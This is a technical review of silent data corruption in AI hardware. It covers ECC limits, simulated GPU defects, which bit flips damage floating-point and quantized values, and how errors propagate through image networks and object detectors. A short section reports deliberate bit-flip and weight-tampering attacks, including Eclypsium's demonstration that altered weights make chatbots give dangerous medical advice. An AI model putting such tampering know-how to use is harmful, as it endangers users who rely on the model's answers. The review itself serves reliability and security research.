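In ByteDance's *SDCs in the Wild*, the number of errors ECC recorded did not correlate with silent corruption. Clock speeds, temperatures and hardware error reports looked the same on the defective GPUs as on healthy ones.

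The beam experiments measured how much ECC helps a neural network when particles cause the errors. On the older of the two GPUs, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues could switch ECC on and off for the on-chip memories. Switching it on had reduced silent errors about tenfold in plain matrix multiplication, but it reduced them by only 13.6 to 22 percent in three image networks. The researchers explain that networks tolerate many of the small errors that ECC removes, while errors from unprotected units remain. Hangs and reported errors rose by up to 30 percent because ECC stops the program when it detects a double flip.

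ECC didn't reduce the errors that mattered most, those that changed which objects the network found. In YOLOv1, a network that draws boxes around objects, these made up 8 percent of silent errors with ECC off and 61 percent with it on. ECC cut silent errors overall by only 21 percent, so by these figures it would have made the harmful ones about six times as frequent. Nothing in the way ECC works would explain such a rise, so the exact percentages are doubtful. The general pattern has a more convincing explanation, which is that ECC repairs isolated flips in memory, while the remaining faults include those in scheduling circuits, which can spoil a whole block of an output matrix.

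ECC can also fail. One of the faulty machines that Lei and colleagues examined stored a 32-bit number during training and later read it back with one bit changed. ECC should have corrected the bit, but it reported no error. The researchers noticed the flip only because their system recomputed the result and compared the two results. They suspect that the ECC failed. *SDCs in the Wild*, also from ByteDance, rules out memory as a source of silent corruption because ECC protects it, but this case is a counterexample.

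### What defects in a GPU's circuits do to its data

Tung and colleagues simulated a GPU gate by gate and found errors that ECC cannot detect. The simulated chip had two of the GPU's processor blocks, with ECC on its caches and memory. They ran 63 small test programs, each performing one operation in one number format, such as adding 32-bit integers or multiplying matrices of half-precision floats. Some programs used the general-purpose cores and others used the Tensor Cores. The experiments took over three million simulator hours.

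About 25,000 of the simulated runs ended in silent corruption, and 28,000 ended in a reported error or a hang. Almost half of the harmful faults therefore went undetected, even though the chip's memory had working ECC.

The silent runs contained about 600 million corrupted values:

| Type of corrupted value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero instead of the correct number | 50.68% |
| Another ordinary but wrong number | 48.31% |
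| Plus infinity | 0.49% |
| NaN | 0.39% |
| Minus infinity | 0.13% |

These are shares of values, not of runs. A silent run had about 24,000 corrupted values on average, but the number varied widely with the location of the fault. Faults in the control logic often corrupted between 20 and 75 percent of a processor block's output, while faults in the arithmetic units usually corrupted much less. A few control faults can therefore outweigh many arithmetic faults in the table, so the table does not show that half of all silent runs consist of zeros. Arithmetic faults still matter because the arithmetic units take up most of the chip's area and therefore contain most of the possible fault sites.

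The zeros are also partly due to the set-up. Each program's output area contained zeros at the start, and they stayed there when a control fault cancelled a calculation. In a running network, the same memory may hold results from an earlier calculation. The same fault would then leave old but plausible numbers, which are harder to spot than a block of zeros.

Infinity and NaN are rare because an ordinary value is usually several flips away from an exponent made up entirely of 1s.

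Single-bit flips accounted for at most 40 percent of the ordinary wrong numbers in any part of the chip, and most of these numbers differed from the correct ones in several bits. Flips were also less frequent towards the high-order bits, so the exponent bits, which can change a value most, flipped least often.

The errors also formed patterns in memory. A GPU runs its threads, the parallel strands of a program, in groups of 32 that share circuits, and corrupted addresses often recurred at intervals of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Lei and colleagues saw a similar pattern on real hardware, where a faulty matrix unit at ByteDance produced wrong values in runs of four, repeated at regular distances across a 768 by 2,048 matrix.

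Tung and colleagues simulated only one kind of defect, a point in the circuit permanently stuck at 0 or 1. They argue that errors from other local defects travel along the same paths and so leave similar patterns. This is reasonable for the shape of the errors but less convincing for their frequency. A factory test can find a point that is always stuck more easily than a path that is late once in a million operations, so the defects that reach data centres are probably subtler than the ones simulated.

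### How realistic is a single flip?

Many fault-injection studies flip one random bit per run. That is a fair model of a particle hitting one unprotected memory cell, but Tung and colleagues' results suggest that it describes defective GPU logic poorly. They propose that software inject errors drawn from the measured mix of zeros, multi-bit flips and regular patterns.

Field data from CPUs look very different. In a 2023 study of Alibaba's production CPUs, which Tung and colleagues cite, single flips made up 72 to 98 percent of the bit-flip corruptions. The gap may come from the chips, since a GPU shares more circuits between parallel calculations. It may also come from the defects, since Alibaba's had survived testing and real use, whereas the simulated ones were sampled from every place where a wire could get stuck. Deciding between these explanations would take bit-level records from many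 defective GPUs. *SDCs in the Wild* gives such detail for only three. Some of the errors were enormous, while one GPU's results were off by less than a thousandth.

The beam experiments are another reason for caution, because a single neutron often corrupted several numbers in an output matrix. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues compared single flips in software with a mixture of faults that included random values across a whole group of threads. On YOLOv3, a later version of the same network, the mixture caused 8.66 times as many harmful silent errors as single flips with 32-bit floats, and 3.53 times as many with half precision. The mixture's share of harmful errors was also close to the share under the beam.

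The bias can also go the other way. If a study gives every bit the same chance of flipping, its flips hit the exponent more often than Tung and colleagues' simulated defects did. The study may therefore overstate the damage to an individual value while missing how many values a real defect corrupts.

A single bit flip is still the smallest test case, because hardware can't make a smaller change to a stored number, and other researchers can repeat it exactly. A network needs protection if one flip can change its answer. Even a network that tolerates any one flip may fail when a defective GPU zeroes a quarter of a layer.

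### What operators have counted

The first large reports of silent data corruption (SDC) concerned CPUs. They came from Meta (Dixit and colleagues, *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, 2021), Google (*Cores that don't count*, 2021) and Alibaba (2023). For AI hardware, *Silent Data Corruptions in AI Systems* (Jiao, Lin and colleagues, Meta, 2024) quotes a notice from Nvidia that its Hopper GPUs "may intermittently experience SDC". The paper also reports six silent corruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3, then Meta's largest language model, on about 16,000 GPUs. These six amount to roughly one per 3.5 million GPU-hours and account for 1.4 percent of the unexpected interruptions in that run.

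*SDCs in the Wild* reports that Google saw a silent data corruption event every week or two while training its Gemini models on TPUs. We can't calculate a rate per device from this without the number of chips.

ByteDance's newer figure comes from a system that checks calculations during training. Lei and colleagues report 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, or one per 1.9 million. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, such as an unexpected NaN. Counting only those three would have given a rate of one per 12 million GPU-hours on the same machines. Differences between companies' reported rates may therefore reflect how thoroughly each company checked for errors.

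ByteDance's rate also fell over time, from 13 incidents in the first half of the period to five in the second, as engineers removed the faulty GPUs. All 18 recurred on the same devices, which suggests lasting defects rather than one-off particle strikes. Operators' reports of about one defective processor in a thousand also suggest this. A summary by the software company ZenML gives the same rate for Meta's devices, compared with one per million for errors from cosmic rays. The summary gives no time period for either number, so the thousandfold difference is only a rough indication, and it applies to data centres on the ground.

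*Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (October 2026), the newest report, describes how Meta added AMD's MI350X GPUs to its training clusters. It gives no incident count, but silent corruption grew with the size of the cluster, and Meta found it the hardest type of failure to control. Meta's own test, which it runs before a machine joins the training pool, caught more than twice as much silent corruption as the vendor's tool.

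All these numbers include only detected faults. At ByteDance, synthetic stress tests missed more than 60 percent of the defective GPUs, and the vendor's diagnostics identified only two of the eight faulty machines that Lei and colleagues tried. Their own system missed at least one faulty GPU, whose error occurred in a part of the model that the system didn't monitor, and they cannot rule out others. The true rates are therefore at least as high as the published ones, by an unknown margin. Research on faulty hardware also depends on detection. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) examines how corruption affects training, using machines that a cloud provider had already withdrawn from service.

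### Deliberate flips

An attacker can also flip bits on purpose. This can do far more damage than fault injection suggests, because an SDC probability is an average over random flips, and an attacker can choose the most harmful one. In *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), Hong and colleagues examined 19 image networks and found that most had at least one weight in which a single chosen flip cut accuracy by more than 90 percent.

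In 2025, University of Toronto researchers showed that such an attack can work on a GPU's memory. They flipped one exponent bit of a weight on an Nvidia RTX A6000, and the model's accuracy collapsed (*U of T researchers find GPU vulnerability with catastrophic effects*). The risk is greatest in cloud services, where customers may share a GPU and one could tamper with another's data.

In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium demonstrated an attack meant to produce particular wrong answers instead of a general collapse. It shared the results first with CNN, which published them in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026). The Taipei reporter 何 (2026) describes two cases in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*. In one, altered weights made a model give a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, a tampered model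 advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once. Eclypsium says that an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing.

Model weights can be corrupted without a hardware fault. *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that a component with enough privileges can change the weights in memory after the system has verified the model. Such a change would be an ordinary write, so the memory would compute matching check bits and ECC would find nothing wrong. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) adds that an attacker might need to compromise only one of the many hardware components in an AI system. These press accounts don't describe the changes as bit flips.

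Nvidia, whose platform Eclypsium used, replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong controls on memory access block them. Eclypsium says the problem isn't specific to Nvidia. The two positions are compatible, since access controls help only until an attacker takes over a trusted component.

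## What one flipped bit does to a number

How much a bit flip changes a number depends on which bit flips and whether it was 0 or 1. In half precision, 0.5 has the pattern 0 01110 0000000000. The exponent bits encode 14, and the format subtracts an offset of 15, so the value is 2⁻¹. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit gives 0.5 × (1 + 1/1024), or about 0.50049. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5. Flipping the top exponent bit changes the encoded exponent from 14 to 30, which gives 2¹⁵, or 32,768.

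The table adds bfloat16 and an 8-bit integer with a scale factor of 1/128, which represents 0.5 as 64.

| Flipped bit | Half precision | bfloat16 | 8-bit integer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| lowest bit | 0.50049 | 0.50391 | 0.50781 |
| highest mantissa bit | 0.75 | 0.75 | – |
| lowest exponent bit | 1 | 1 | – |
| second-highest exponent bit | 0.00195 | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ | – |
| highest exponent bit | 32,768 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | – |
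| highest bit below the sign | – | – | 0 |
| sign bit | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

In the integer format, flipping one bit changes the stored integer by at most 128. Each integer step represents 1/128, so the value changes by at most 1.0.

### Huge but finite

Flipping the top exponent bit of 1.0, unlike that of 0.5, gives infinity in both 16-bit float formats. The exponent bits of 1.0 are a 0 followed by 1s, so the flip makes them all 1s. The same flip turns 1.5 into NaN because its mantissa isn't zero. In 2.0 the top exponent bit is already 1, and flipping it gives 0.

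A program that tests for infinity and NaN would catch the flip in 1.0 but miss the one in 0.5, which can still do a lot of damage. If the network multiplies the resulting 32,768 by an activation of 0.1, it adds about 3,277 to a sum where the correct term was 0.05, and none of these values is infinity or NaN. Sometimes the next step makes the error detectable. For example, multiplying 1.7 × 10³⁸ by 3 in bfloat16 gives infinity because the product exceeds the format's largest value.

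In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried such a test, which checks for infinity and NaN, while training two small language models. They repeatedly picked ten values and flipped four random bits in each. Without the test, the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, ended up 4.04 and 5.43 higher than in fault-free training. With the test on, the increases were the same to two decimal places. When the researchers corrupted 100,000 values at a time, the test allowed training to finish instead of breaking down, though the resulting models were much worse than the fault-free ones.

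### Why flips from 0 to 1 do the most harm

Suppose exponent bit $j$ flips, counting from 0 at the lowest exponent bit. As long as the old and new values are both ordinary finite numbers, Xia and colleagues give the change in size as

$$\frac{|x'|}{|x|} = \begin{cases} 2^{2^j} & \text{if the bit was 0} \\ 2^{-2^j} & \text{if the bit was 1} \end{cases}$$

The factor squares with each step up: 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536. Half precision stops there, while bfloat16 goes on to 2¹²⁸.

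A flip from 1 to 0 can at worst shrink a number to almost zero. If this happens to 0.5 in a sum of a thousand terms, the error is about 0.5, the same as leaving that term out. A flip from 0 to 1 can add an error many times larger than the whole sum.

Most numbers in a neural network are close to zero, and any number smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 as its top exponent bit. Flipping that bit always increases the number's magnitude, and it is the only bit whose flip can make a small weight large. In bfloat16, while the top exponent bit is 0, the stored exponent can't exceed 127, so the magnitude stays below 2 whichever other bit flips.

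The pattern changes for numbers above 2. The exponent bits of 3.0 are a 1 followed by 0s. Flipping the top bit shrinks the number to almost zero, but flipping the next bit multiplies it by 2⁶⁴, to about 5.5 × 10¹⁹. Activations often exceed 2 even where weights don't, which may be why some experiments find several dangerous exponent bits and others find only one.

In *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) saw the same asymmetry with permanent faults. They held the lowest exponent bit of half-precision numbers at 1, which at most doubles a number. A language model's perplexity rose by a factor of 1.05 with 0.1 percent of the values affected, and by a factor of 30 with 5 percent affected. Holding the bit at 0 did little harm at any fault rate they tried.

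Surprisingly, holding the sign bit at 0, which makes every affected number positive, could raise perplexity more than 1,500-fold, while holding it at 1 raised it by less than 10 percent. The researchers had targeted attention scores, which determine how much weight a transformer gives each earlier word and are mostly negative or close to zero. A sign flip that is harmless in a single number may therefore do damage when it affects thousands.

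### Which bits changed the answer

In the image networks that Li and colleagues tested, only flips in the high exponent bits of floating-point numbers were likely to change the top label. Flips from 0 to 1 did so more often than flips from 1 to 0. Larger errors were more likely to change the label. In AlexNet with half precision, 80 percent of the wrong values that changed the label lay outside the range of the fault-free activations, compared with 9.67 percent of those that didn't.

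They also tested fixed-point formats, which store a number as an integer with the binary point in a fixed place. Two of these had 32 bits, including a sign bit. One had 21 bits before the point and 10 after it, and the other had 5 before and 26 after. Bit 30, the highest below the sign, is worth 1,048,576 in the first format and 16 in the second. In the image network CaffeNet, flipping that bit caused SDC 26.65 percent of the time in the first format and 0.22 percent of the time in the second.

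The wide fixed-point format also did worse than floating point. In AlexNet, its overall SDC probability was 7.19 percent, compared with 0.38 percent for 32-bit floats, even though floats can represent far larger numbers. A likely reason is that the fixed-point format has more bits that can cause large errors. Eleven of its bits are each worth 1,024 or more, while no fault-free activation in AlexNet exceeded 692 in magnitude. A 32-bit float has only a few bits that can do comparable damage.

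Li and colleagues therefore advise designers to choose a format with just enough range. For AlexNet, switching from the wide format to the narrow one cut the estimated failure rate of the arithmetic units from 0.42 to 0.002 FIT. But the narrow format can't represent values above 32, so it clips many of AlexNet's correct activations. The SDC probability doesn't reflect any accuracy lost to this clipping, because the fault-free run is clipped in the same way.

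Language models show a similar pattern. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped single bits in half-precision activations while the models were reading their prompts. Microsoft's Phi model normally gives correct answers to 84.00 percent of the yes-or-no questions in the BoolQ test. Flipping bit 14, the top exponent bit, lowered this to 62.79 percent. Flips at other positions gave between 80.46 and 92.89 percent. A bit flip is unlikely to make a model nearly nine points better, so these scores are probably noisy, and small differences between bits mean little. The drop at bit 14 is much larger, and it recurred with two other models and on a second test.

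Mubarik and colleagues tested which bits can flip without harming a model's output. In each of 16 models, they flipped the same bit in every number of a chosen set, moving to higher bits until quality suffered. Flipping any one of the lowest 6 bits in half precision, 4 in bfloat16 or 15 in 32-bit floats was safe in every model. Text-to-image generators were the most sensitive in the two 16-bit formats, while most language models and image classifiers tolerated flips several positions higher. Above the limit, quality could drop sharply from one bit to the next. In Llama-3 8B, flipping bit 11 in 1 percent of the values raised perplexity from 6.64 to 7.01, and flipping bit 12 instead raised it to 98.6. Both are exponent bits, but a flip changes a number by a factor of 4 at bit 11 and 16 at bit 12.

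Safe here means that average quality held up, though the output could still change. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, flipped one bfloat16 bit at a time in the stored calculations that a server reuses for prompts with the same beginning. Flips at bit 14 caused about 72 percent of the cases in which the text collapsed into nonsense, and flips at bits 11 to 13 caused the rest. Flips at the other positions almost always left the text coherent. But one flip at bit 3, in the middle of the mantissa, changed the stored number by at most about 6 percent and still replaced "Helium" with "Oxygen" in a list of example names for an atom.

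The effect of a flip also depends on its position during training. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped bits in the bfloat16 inputs to matrix multiplications. Mantissa and sign flips had no noticeable effect on the finished model's loss, its average prediction error. Flips at bits 12 to 14 led to NaN. Flips at bits 10 and 11 raised the loss without producing any NaN, so a NaN test would miss them.

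### Which number format holds up best

Huang and colleagues rank four number formats by how well language models recover from a flip. Quantized integers come first, followed by half precision, 32-bit floats and bfloat16. The researchers attribute bfloat16's last place to its large exponent field. Both bfloat16 and 32-bit floats have eight exponent bits, so a single flip can enlarge a number just as much in either format. Bfloat16 presumably does worse because a random flip hits its exponent in 8 cases out of 16, compared with 8 out of 32 for 32-bit floats.

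This ranking assumes that one flip has already happened. A model with 32-bit weights uses twice as much memory as the same model in bfloat16, so it should have about twice as many random memory flips. That would cancel its lower chance of failure per flip, so I expect the two formats to fail about equally often from flips in stored weights.

Using integers can also reduce accuracy when no fault occurs. Huang and colleagues switched one type of layer in Phi to 8-bit integers and left the rest in half precision. On BoolQ, accuracy with an injected fault rose from 79.35 to 81.74 percent, but accuracy without a fault fell from 84.00 to 82.93 percent. By these figures, the change would raise average accuracy only if faults struck more than about three runs in ten. On hardware that rarely fails, saving memory and energy is a much better reason to use integers than fault tolerance.

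### The expected error of a sum

Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, calculate the average damage that random flips in the weights do to a sum. Let the correct output be $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$, with weights $w_i$ and inputs $x_i$. Every bit of every weight flips with probability $p$, independently of all the others. If $w_i'$ is the weight after any flips and $y'$ the resulting output, the expected squared error is

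$$E[(y'-y)^2] = \sum_i x_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(w_i') + \Big(\sum_i x_i\,(E[w_i'] - w_i)\Big)^2$$

The first term comes from the scatter of the corrupted weights, and the second from any average shift up or down. For integers with $B$ bits this becomes

$$E[(y'-y)^2] = p(1-p)\,\frac{4^B-1}{3}\sum_i x_i^2 + p^2\Big(\sum_i x_i\,(1+2w_i)\Big)^2$$

The fraction is the sum of the bits' squared place values (1 + 4 + 16 and so on), which is 21,845 for 8-bit integers. A scale factor of 1/128 divides the squared error by 128², leaving about 1.33. When flips are rare, the second term is negligible, and a weight whose input is 1 contributes about 1.33$p$.

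For a half-precision weight of 0.5, the top exponent bit alone contributes $p$ × 32,767.5², or about 1.07 billion times $p$, to the expected squared error. That is roughly 800 million times the contribution of all eight bits of the 8-bit weight combined. In bfloat16, the same bit contributes about 2.9 × 10⁷⁶ times $p$.

These ratios exaggerate the practical difference. An error of 30,000 can already ruin a sum, and an error of 10³⁸ does little more damage, but squaring the errors makes the second count far more. The floating-point calculation also leaves out flips that produce infinity or NaN. This makes a weight of 1.0 look much safer than one of 0.5, because the worst flip of 1.0 is excluded from the average.

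The assumption that bits flip independently suits isolated flips in memory. Bacellar and colleagues note that stuck cells and bursts of errors would add terms for the correlation between flips. Defective GPU logic fits the assumption poorly, since in simulations it usually changed several bits of a number at once and often changed many numbers together.

Several flips in one number may not be much worse than one. When Mubarik and colleagues flipped two or three neighbouring bits, the highest flipped bit largely determined the damage. When Huang and colleagues put two random flips into the same weight of Phi, its accuracy averaged 61.92 percent over 13 tests, compared with 63.97 percent for one flip. Two random flips are more likely than one to hit a dangerous bit.

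### When integers share a scale factor

The scale factor is a weak point in quantized networks, because the limit of 1.0 in the first example holds only if the scale factor is intact. *One Flip Away from Chaos* (Gongye and Fei, 2024) examines what happens when it is corrupted.

In one example from Gongye and Fei, the accelerator divides a layer's sums by a scale factor of 134, or 10000110 in binary, to fit them back into 8 bits. If the top bit flips, the factor becomes 6 and the results are about 22 times too large, so the chip clips most of them to the highest or lowest value it can store. Gongye and Fei flipped the top bit of the scale factor in one layer at a time. More than half of these flips in the image network ResNet-18, and 35 percent in the larger ResNet-50, reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing among 1,000 labels.

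They also flipped the bits of a complete model file one by one. The file held a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, and they ran each altered version on an AMD accelerator:

| Result of the flip | Share of bits |
|---|---|
| accuracy unchanged | 63.9% |
| minor loss of accuracy | 14.9% |
| severe loss of accuracy | 4.5% |
| program failed to run | 8.7% |
| system locked up | 8.1% |

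Only 0.33 percent of the bits that stored weights and biases were critical. Most of the harmful flips were in the rest of the file, which contained the accelerator's instructions, including the scale factors. When the researchers repeated the test with a common file format for CPUs, 40 percent of the flips stopped the program, so those failures were not silent, and only 0.1 percent caused a severe loss of accuracy.

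These percentages don't apply to large models, because weights and biases took up only about a tenth of this file but take up nearly all of a language model's. Bacellar and colleagues give the chance that a random flip in a layer hits the shared scale factor or offset instead of a weight. For a layer with a million 8-bit weights, a 32-bit scale factor and an 8-bit offset, the chance is 40 in 8,000,040, or about one in 200,000. Integer weights can therefore be safer against random faults even though the scale factor and offset are excellent targets for an attacker.

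Newer 4-bit formats change these odds because they use many more scale factors. *Golden Ruler*, a 2026 catalogue of number formats, describes MXFP4, which has an 8-bit scale factor for every 32 values, and Nvidia's NVFP4, which has one for every 16. Scale factors make up about 6 percent of the stored bits in MXFP4 and 11 percent in NVFP4, so a random flip will hit one fairly often. The flip then affects only 32 or 16 values instead of a whole layer, but the size of the error differs greatly between the two formats. MXFP4's scale factor consists entirely of exponent bits, and flipping the top one can multiply all 32 values by 2¹²⁸. NVFP4's scale factor has only four exponent bits, and flipping the top one can multiply all 16 values by 256.

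## How a wrong value reaches the output of an image network

When a bit flip changes a weight from 0.5 to 32,768, the damage depends on the calculations that follow. Some steps in an image network erase the error, and others spread it to thousands of activations.

### One flip in two neurons

A neuron is the part of a layer that computes one output number. A neuron with weights 0.5 and −0.25, no bias, and inputs 1 and 1 computes a sum of 0.25. ReLU doesn't change positive numbers, so the next layer receives 0.25. If the weights are stored in half precision and the top exponent bit of the first weight flips, the next layer receives about 32,768 instead.

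A second neuron has weights −0.5 and 0.25. With the same inputs, its sum is −0.25, which ReLU turns into 0. The same flip changes the sum to about −32,768, but ReLU also turns that into 0, which masks the fault.

A flipped weight stays wrong for later pictures, which may bring other inputs. The table gives the outputs after ReLU:

| Inputs | First neuron, correct | First neuron, faulty | Second neuron, correct | Second neuron, faulty |
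|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.25 | about 32,768 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | about 32,768 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the second row, ReLU no longer masks the fault in the second neuron, but it limits the error to 0.25. In the third row, the wrong weight has no effect in either neuron because the chip multiplies it by zero. This happens often because ReLU produces many zeros.

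The large positive value from the first neuron can change the label. Suppose this neuron feeds the layer that scores the labels, and its weights are 0.01 for "truck" and 0.03 for "bird". Without the fault, the scores are 9 for "truck" and 2 for "bird". The wrong activation adds about 328 to the "truck" score and 983 to the "bird" score, bringing them to 337 and 985, so the label changes from "truck" to "bird". Many networks then convert scores to confidences with softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. With a gap of 648 between the scores, the confidence in "bird" is practically 100 percent.

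The picture has almost no influence on this answer, because the network chooses the label with the largest weight from the corrupted neuron. Li and colleagues found many bit flips that made a network mislabel a truck. They don't show the calculation that led the network to label a truck as a bird, but one like this would produce that result.

### Masking by pooling and normalization

If a pooling area holds 0.3, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5, only the largest value, 0.8, passes to the next layer. A flip that shrinks the 0.3 to almost nothing has no effect, and shrinking the 0.8 that much only lowers the result to 0.5. But if a flip turns the 0.1 into 32,768, pooling selects the wrong value and discards the three correct ones.

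Normalization can shrink even a huge error. AlexNet uses a type called local response normalization after its first two layers. In the network's original design, it divides each activation by

$$(2 + 0.0001\,S)^{0.75}$$

where $S$ is the sum of the squares of that activation and its neighbours. The neighbours are the activations at the same position in up to four adjacent feature maps, a feature map being the grid of outputs that one filter (a block of weights) produces. An activation of 10 with small neighbours becomes about 5.9. If a flip raises it to 32,768, the divisor grows to about 5,900 and the result is about 5.5, provided that the chip computes the squares in a format wide enough to hold them.

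Normalization also shrinks the correct activations next to the wrong one. A correct activation of 10, for example, is divided by nearly the same number and becomes about 0.002. Normalization therefore replaces one enormous error with a few moderate ones, which later layers are more likely to absorb.

Li and colleagues flipped bits in the first layer and measured how far the activations in each layer then differed from the fault-free ones. In AlexNet and the similar CaffeNet, which use normalization, the difference fell sharply from the first layer to the second. It stayed roughly constant in ConvNet and NiN, which have no normalization.

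### How one error becomes many

In a convolutional layer with filters of 3 by 3 weights, one wrong activation enters nine sums per filter, or 2,304 sums if the layer has 256 filters. A second layer of the same kind widens the affected area from 3 by 3 to 5 by 5 positions in every feature map. A fully connected layer spreads the error to all its outputs.

A wrong weight in a convolutional layer can corrupt a whole feature map. AlexNet's first layer, for example, applies each filter at 55 by 55 positions, so one wrong weight enters 3,025 sums per image. In a fully connected layer, each weight enters only one sum per image.

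The hardware's buffers add another route, since a flip there spoils every calculation that reads the value before the chip overwrites it.

### The 2017 measurements

Much of the later research builds on the study by Li and colleagues. They modified a simulator so that each line of code corresponded to a part of an accelerator, and ran four image networks on it. ConvNet has three convolutional and two fully connected layers, AlexNet and CaffeNet each have five convolutional and three fully connected layers, and NiN has twelve convolutional layers. For each latch, a small storage cell in the arithmetic units, they injected 3,000 random bit flips, one per run.

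In AlexNet with half precision, pooling or ReLU masked an average of 84.36 percent of the faults before they could change any bit in the last layer. The paper also gives the share of faults that did reach the last layer, which ranges from 19.38 percent for faults in the first layer to 1.63 percent for those in the fifth. These shares average 8.3 percent across the five layers, which would put the masked share nearer 92 percent. The two results agree only if the 84.36 percent average weights the layers unequally, but both mean that the large majority of faults were masked.

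Even an error that reaches the last layer usually doesn't change the ranking of the labels. About 156 of every 1,000 flips would alter something in the last layer, by the paper's average, and about 9 would change the ranking.

The size of an error matters more than the number of activations it reaches. Faults in AlexNet's first layer reached the last layer most often, but they rarely changed the label because normalization had shrunk the errors. Faults in the fully connected layers at the end changed the label more often. These layers have no normalization after them and directly determine how the classes are ranked.

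Li and colleagues also injected faults into the buffers of Eyeriss, a published accelerator design that uses 16-bit fixed-point numbers. The table shows how often a flip changed the top label:

| Network | Main on-chip buffer | Weight memory | Image register | Partial-sum register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 69.70% | 66.37% | 70.90% | 27.98% |
| AlexNet | 0.16% | 3.17% | 0.00% | 0.06% |
| CaffeNet | 0.07% | 2.87% | 0.00% | 0.17% |
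| NiN | 0.03% | 4.13% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

In the three larger networks, the weight memory is the most vulnerable, as expected, because convolution reuses weights. A value in the image register affects only one row of a feature map, and a value in the partial-sum register affects only the next addition. The zeros don't prove that a flip can never change the label, because 3,000 flips without a changed label are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.1 percent.

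Li and colleagues attribute ConvNet's poor results to its small number of layers. The size of its activations probably matters too. In this format, flipping the highest bit below the sign changes a number by 16. ConvNet's fault-free activations never exceed 12, and in its first three layers they stay below 2.2, so a change of 16 is very large by comparison. In AlexNet's first layer, where activations are far larger, a wrong value of 16 is within the normal range.

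Even so, a rate of 70 percent is hard to explain. If every flip in the sign bit and the five bits before the binary point changed the label, the rate would be 37.5 percent. Many flips that changed the value by a half or less must also have changed the label. The difference between ConvNet and the larger networks is far too wide to be chance, but the exact figure may not apply to other small networks.

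### Phantom and missing objects

A classifier gives one label per picture. A self-driving car also needs the location of each object, so it uses an object detector, which draws a labelled box around each one. A single bit flip can therefore change the boxes as well as the labels.

In *Hardware faults that matter* (2022), Qutub, Geissler and colleagues tested three object detectors on street scenes and everyday photographs. They flipped one random bit per image, in an activation or a weight of a convolutional layer, and compared the detections with those from a fault-free run. They counted an image as silently corrupted if the number of false or missed objects changed and no NaN or infinity appeared. Flips in activations silently corrupted 0.4 to 1.8 percent of images, and flips in weights 1.5 to 4.2 percent.

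These rates are low, but the corrupted detections were often useless. On the photographs, a harmful flip in an activation made the detector YOLOv3 report 333 additional false objects on average and miss 42 percent of the objects it had correctly found before. Faster R-CNN, which has a different design, added no false objects but missed between 10 and 33 percent of the real ones. In some models, flipping particular bits caused the detector to miss about 90 percent of the real objects. A car relying on such a detector could brake unnecessarily for a false object or hit a real one that the detector missed.

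YOLOv3's average confidence also rose from about 0.5 in fault-free images to 0.99 in corrupted ones, so discarding low-confidence detections would not remove the phantoms.

High confidence also distorts average precision, the usual score for detectors. The score is calculated by ranking the detections from all images together by confidence, and it is higher when correct detections come first. Confident phantoms from a few images push down correct detections from all the others. With flips in the weights, YOLOv3's score on one set of street scenes fell from 89.4 to 34.4 percent, although only 3.2 percent of the images were corrupted. Faster R-CNN's score changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, even though 0.7 percent of the images lost, on average, a third of their objects. Qutub and colleagues therefore argue for counting corrupted images and reporting separately how severely they are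 corrupted.

A car's software usually tracks objects over several frames and can ignore one that appears only for an instant. A permanent defect may defeat this safeguard. Qutub and colleagues held single exponent bits at 1 while YOLOv3 processed a driving video of 126 frames. They counted a phantom object as lasting if it stayed in about the same place for at least 10 of 15 frames, or a third of a second. When the stuck bit was the top exponent bit of a weight, a lasting phantom appeared in 96 percent of cases and covered more than 81 percent of the image on average. Averaged over all 32 bits, the chance of a lasting phantom was about 3 percent. The test used only one short video, so the percentages may differ for other scenes.

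### Measuring which weights matter

A chip designer can't tell from an average over a whole network which numbers need the best protection. In *PVF*, Jiao, Lin and colleagues (2024) define the Parameter Vulnerability Factor as the probability that corrupting a particular weight or group of weights leads to a wrong output. To measure it, they flip one or more random bits in a chosen group of weights in a trained model, then run the model on test data. They repeat this $N$ times with new flips and inputs. The factor is $D/N$, where $D$ is the number of correct answers that became wrong.

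SDC-1 records every change in the top label, so unlike the Parameter Vulnerability Factor, it counts flips that replace one wrong label with another.

The main test used a recommendation model, which predicts whether a user will click on something. A single flip in its top layers, which make the final prediction, had a 0.4 percent chance of producing a wrong result. For most of its embedding tables, huge lookup tables with a row of numbers for each item or category, the chance was below 0.0001 percent, because a wrong row matters only when the model looks it up for a user. Jiao and colleagues restate the 0.4 percent as four wrong results in every 1,000, which is true only if a flip hits the top layers in each of those 1,000 runs.

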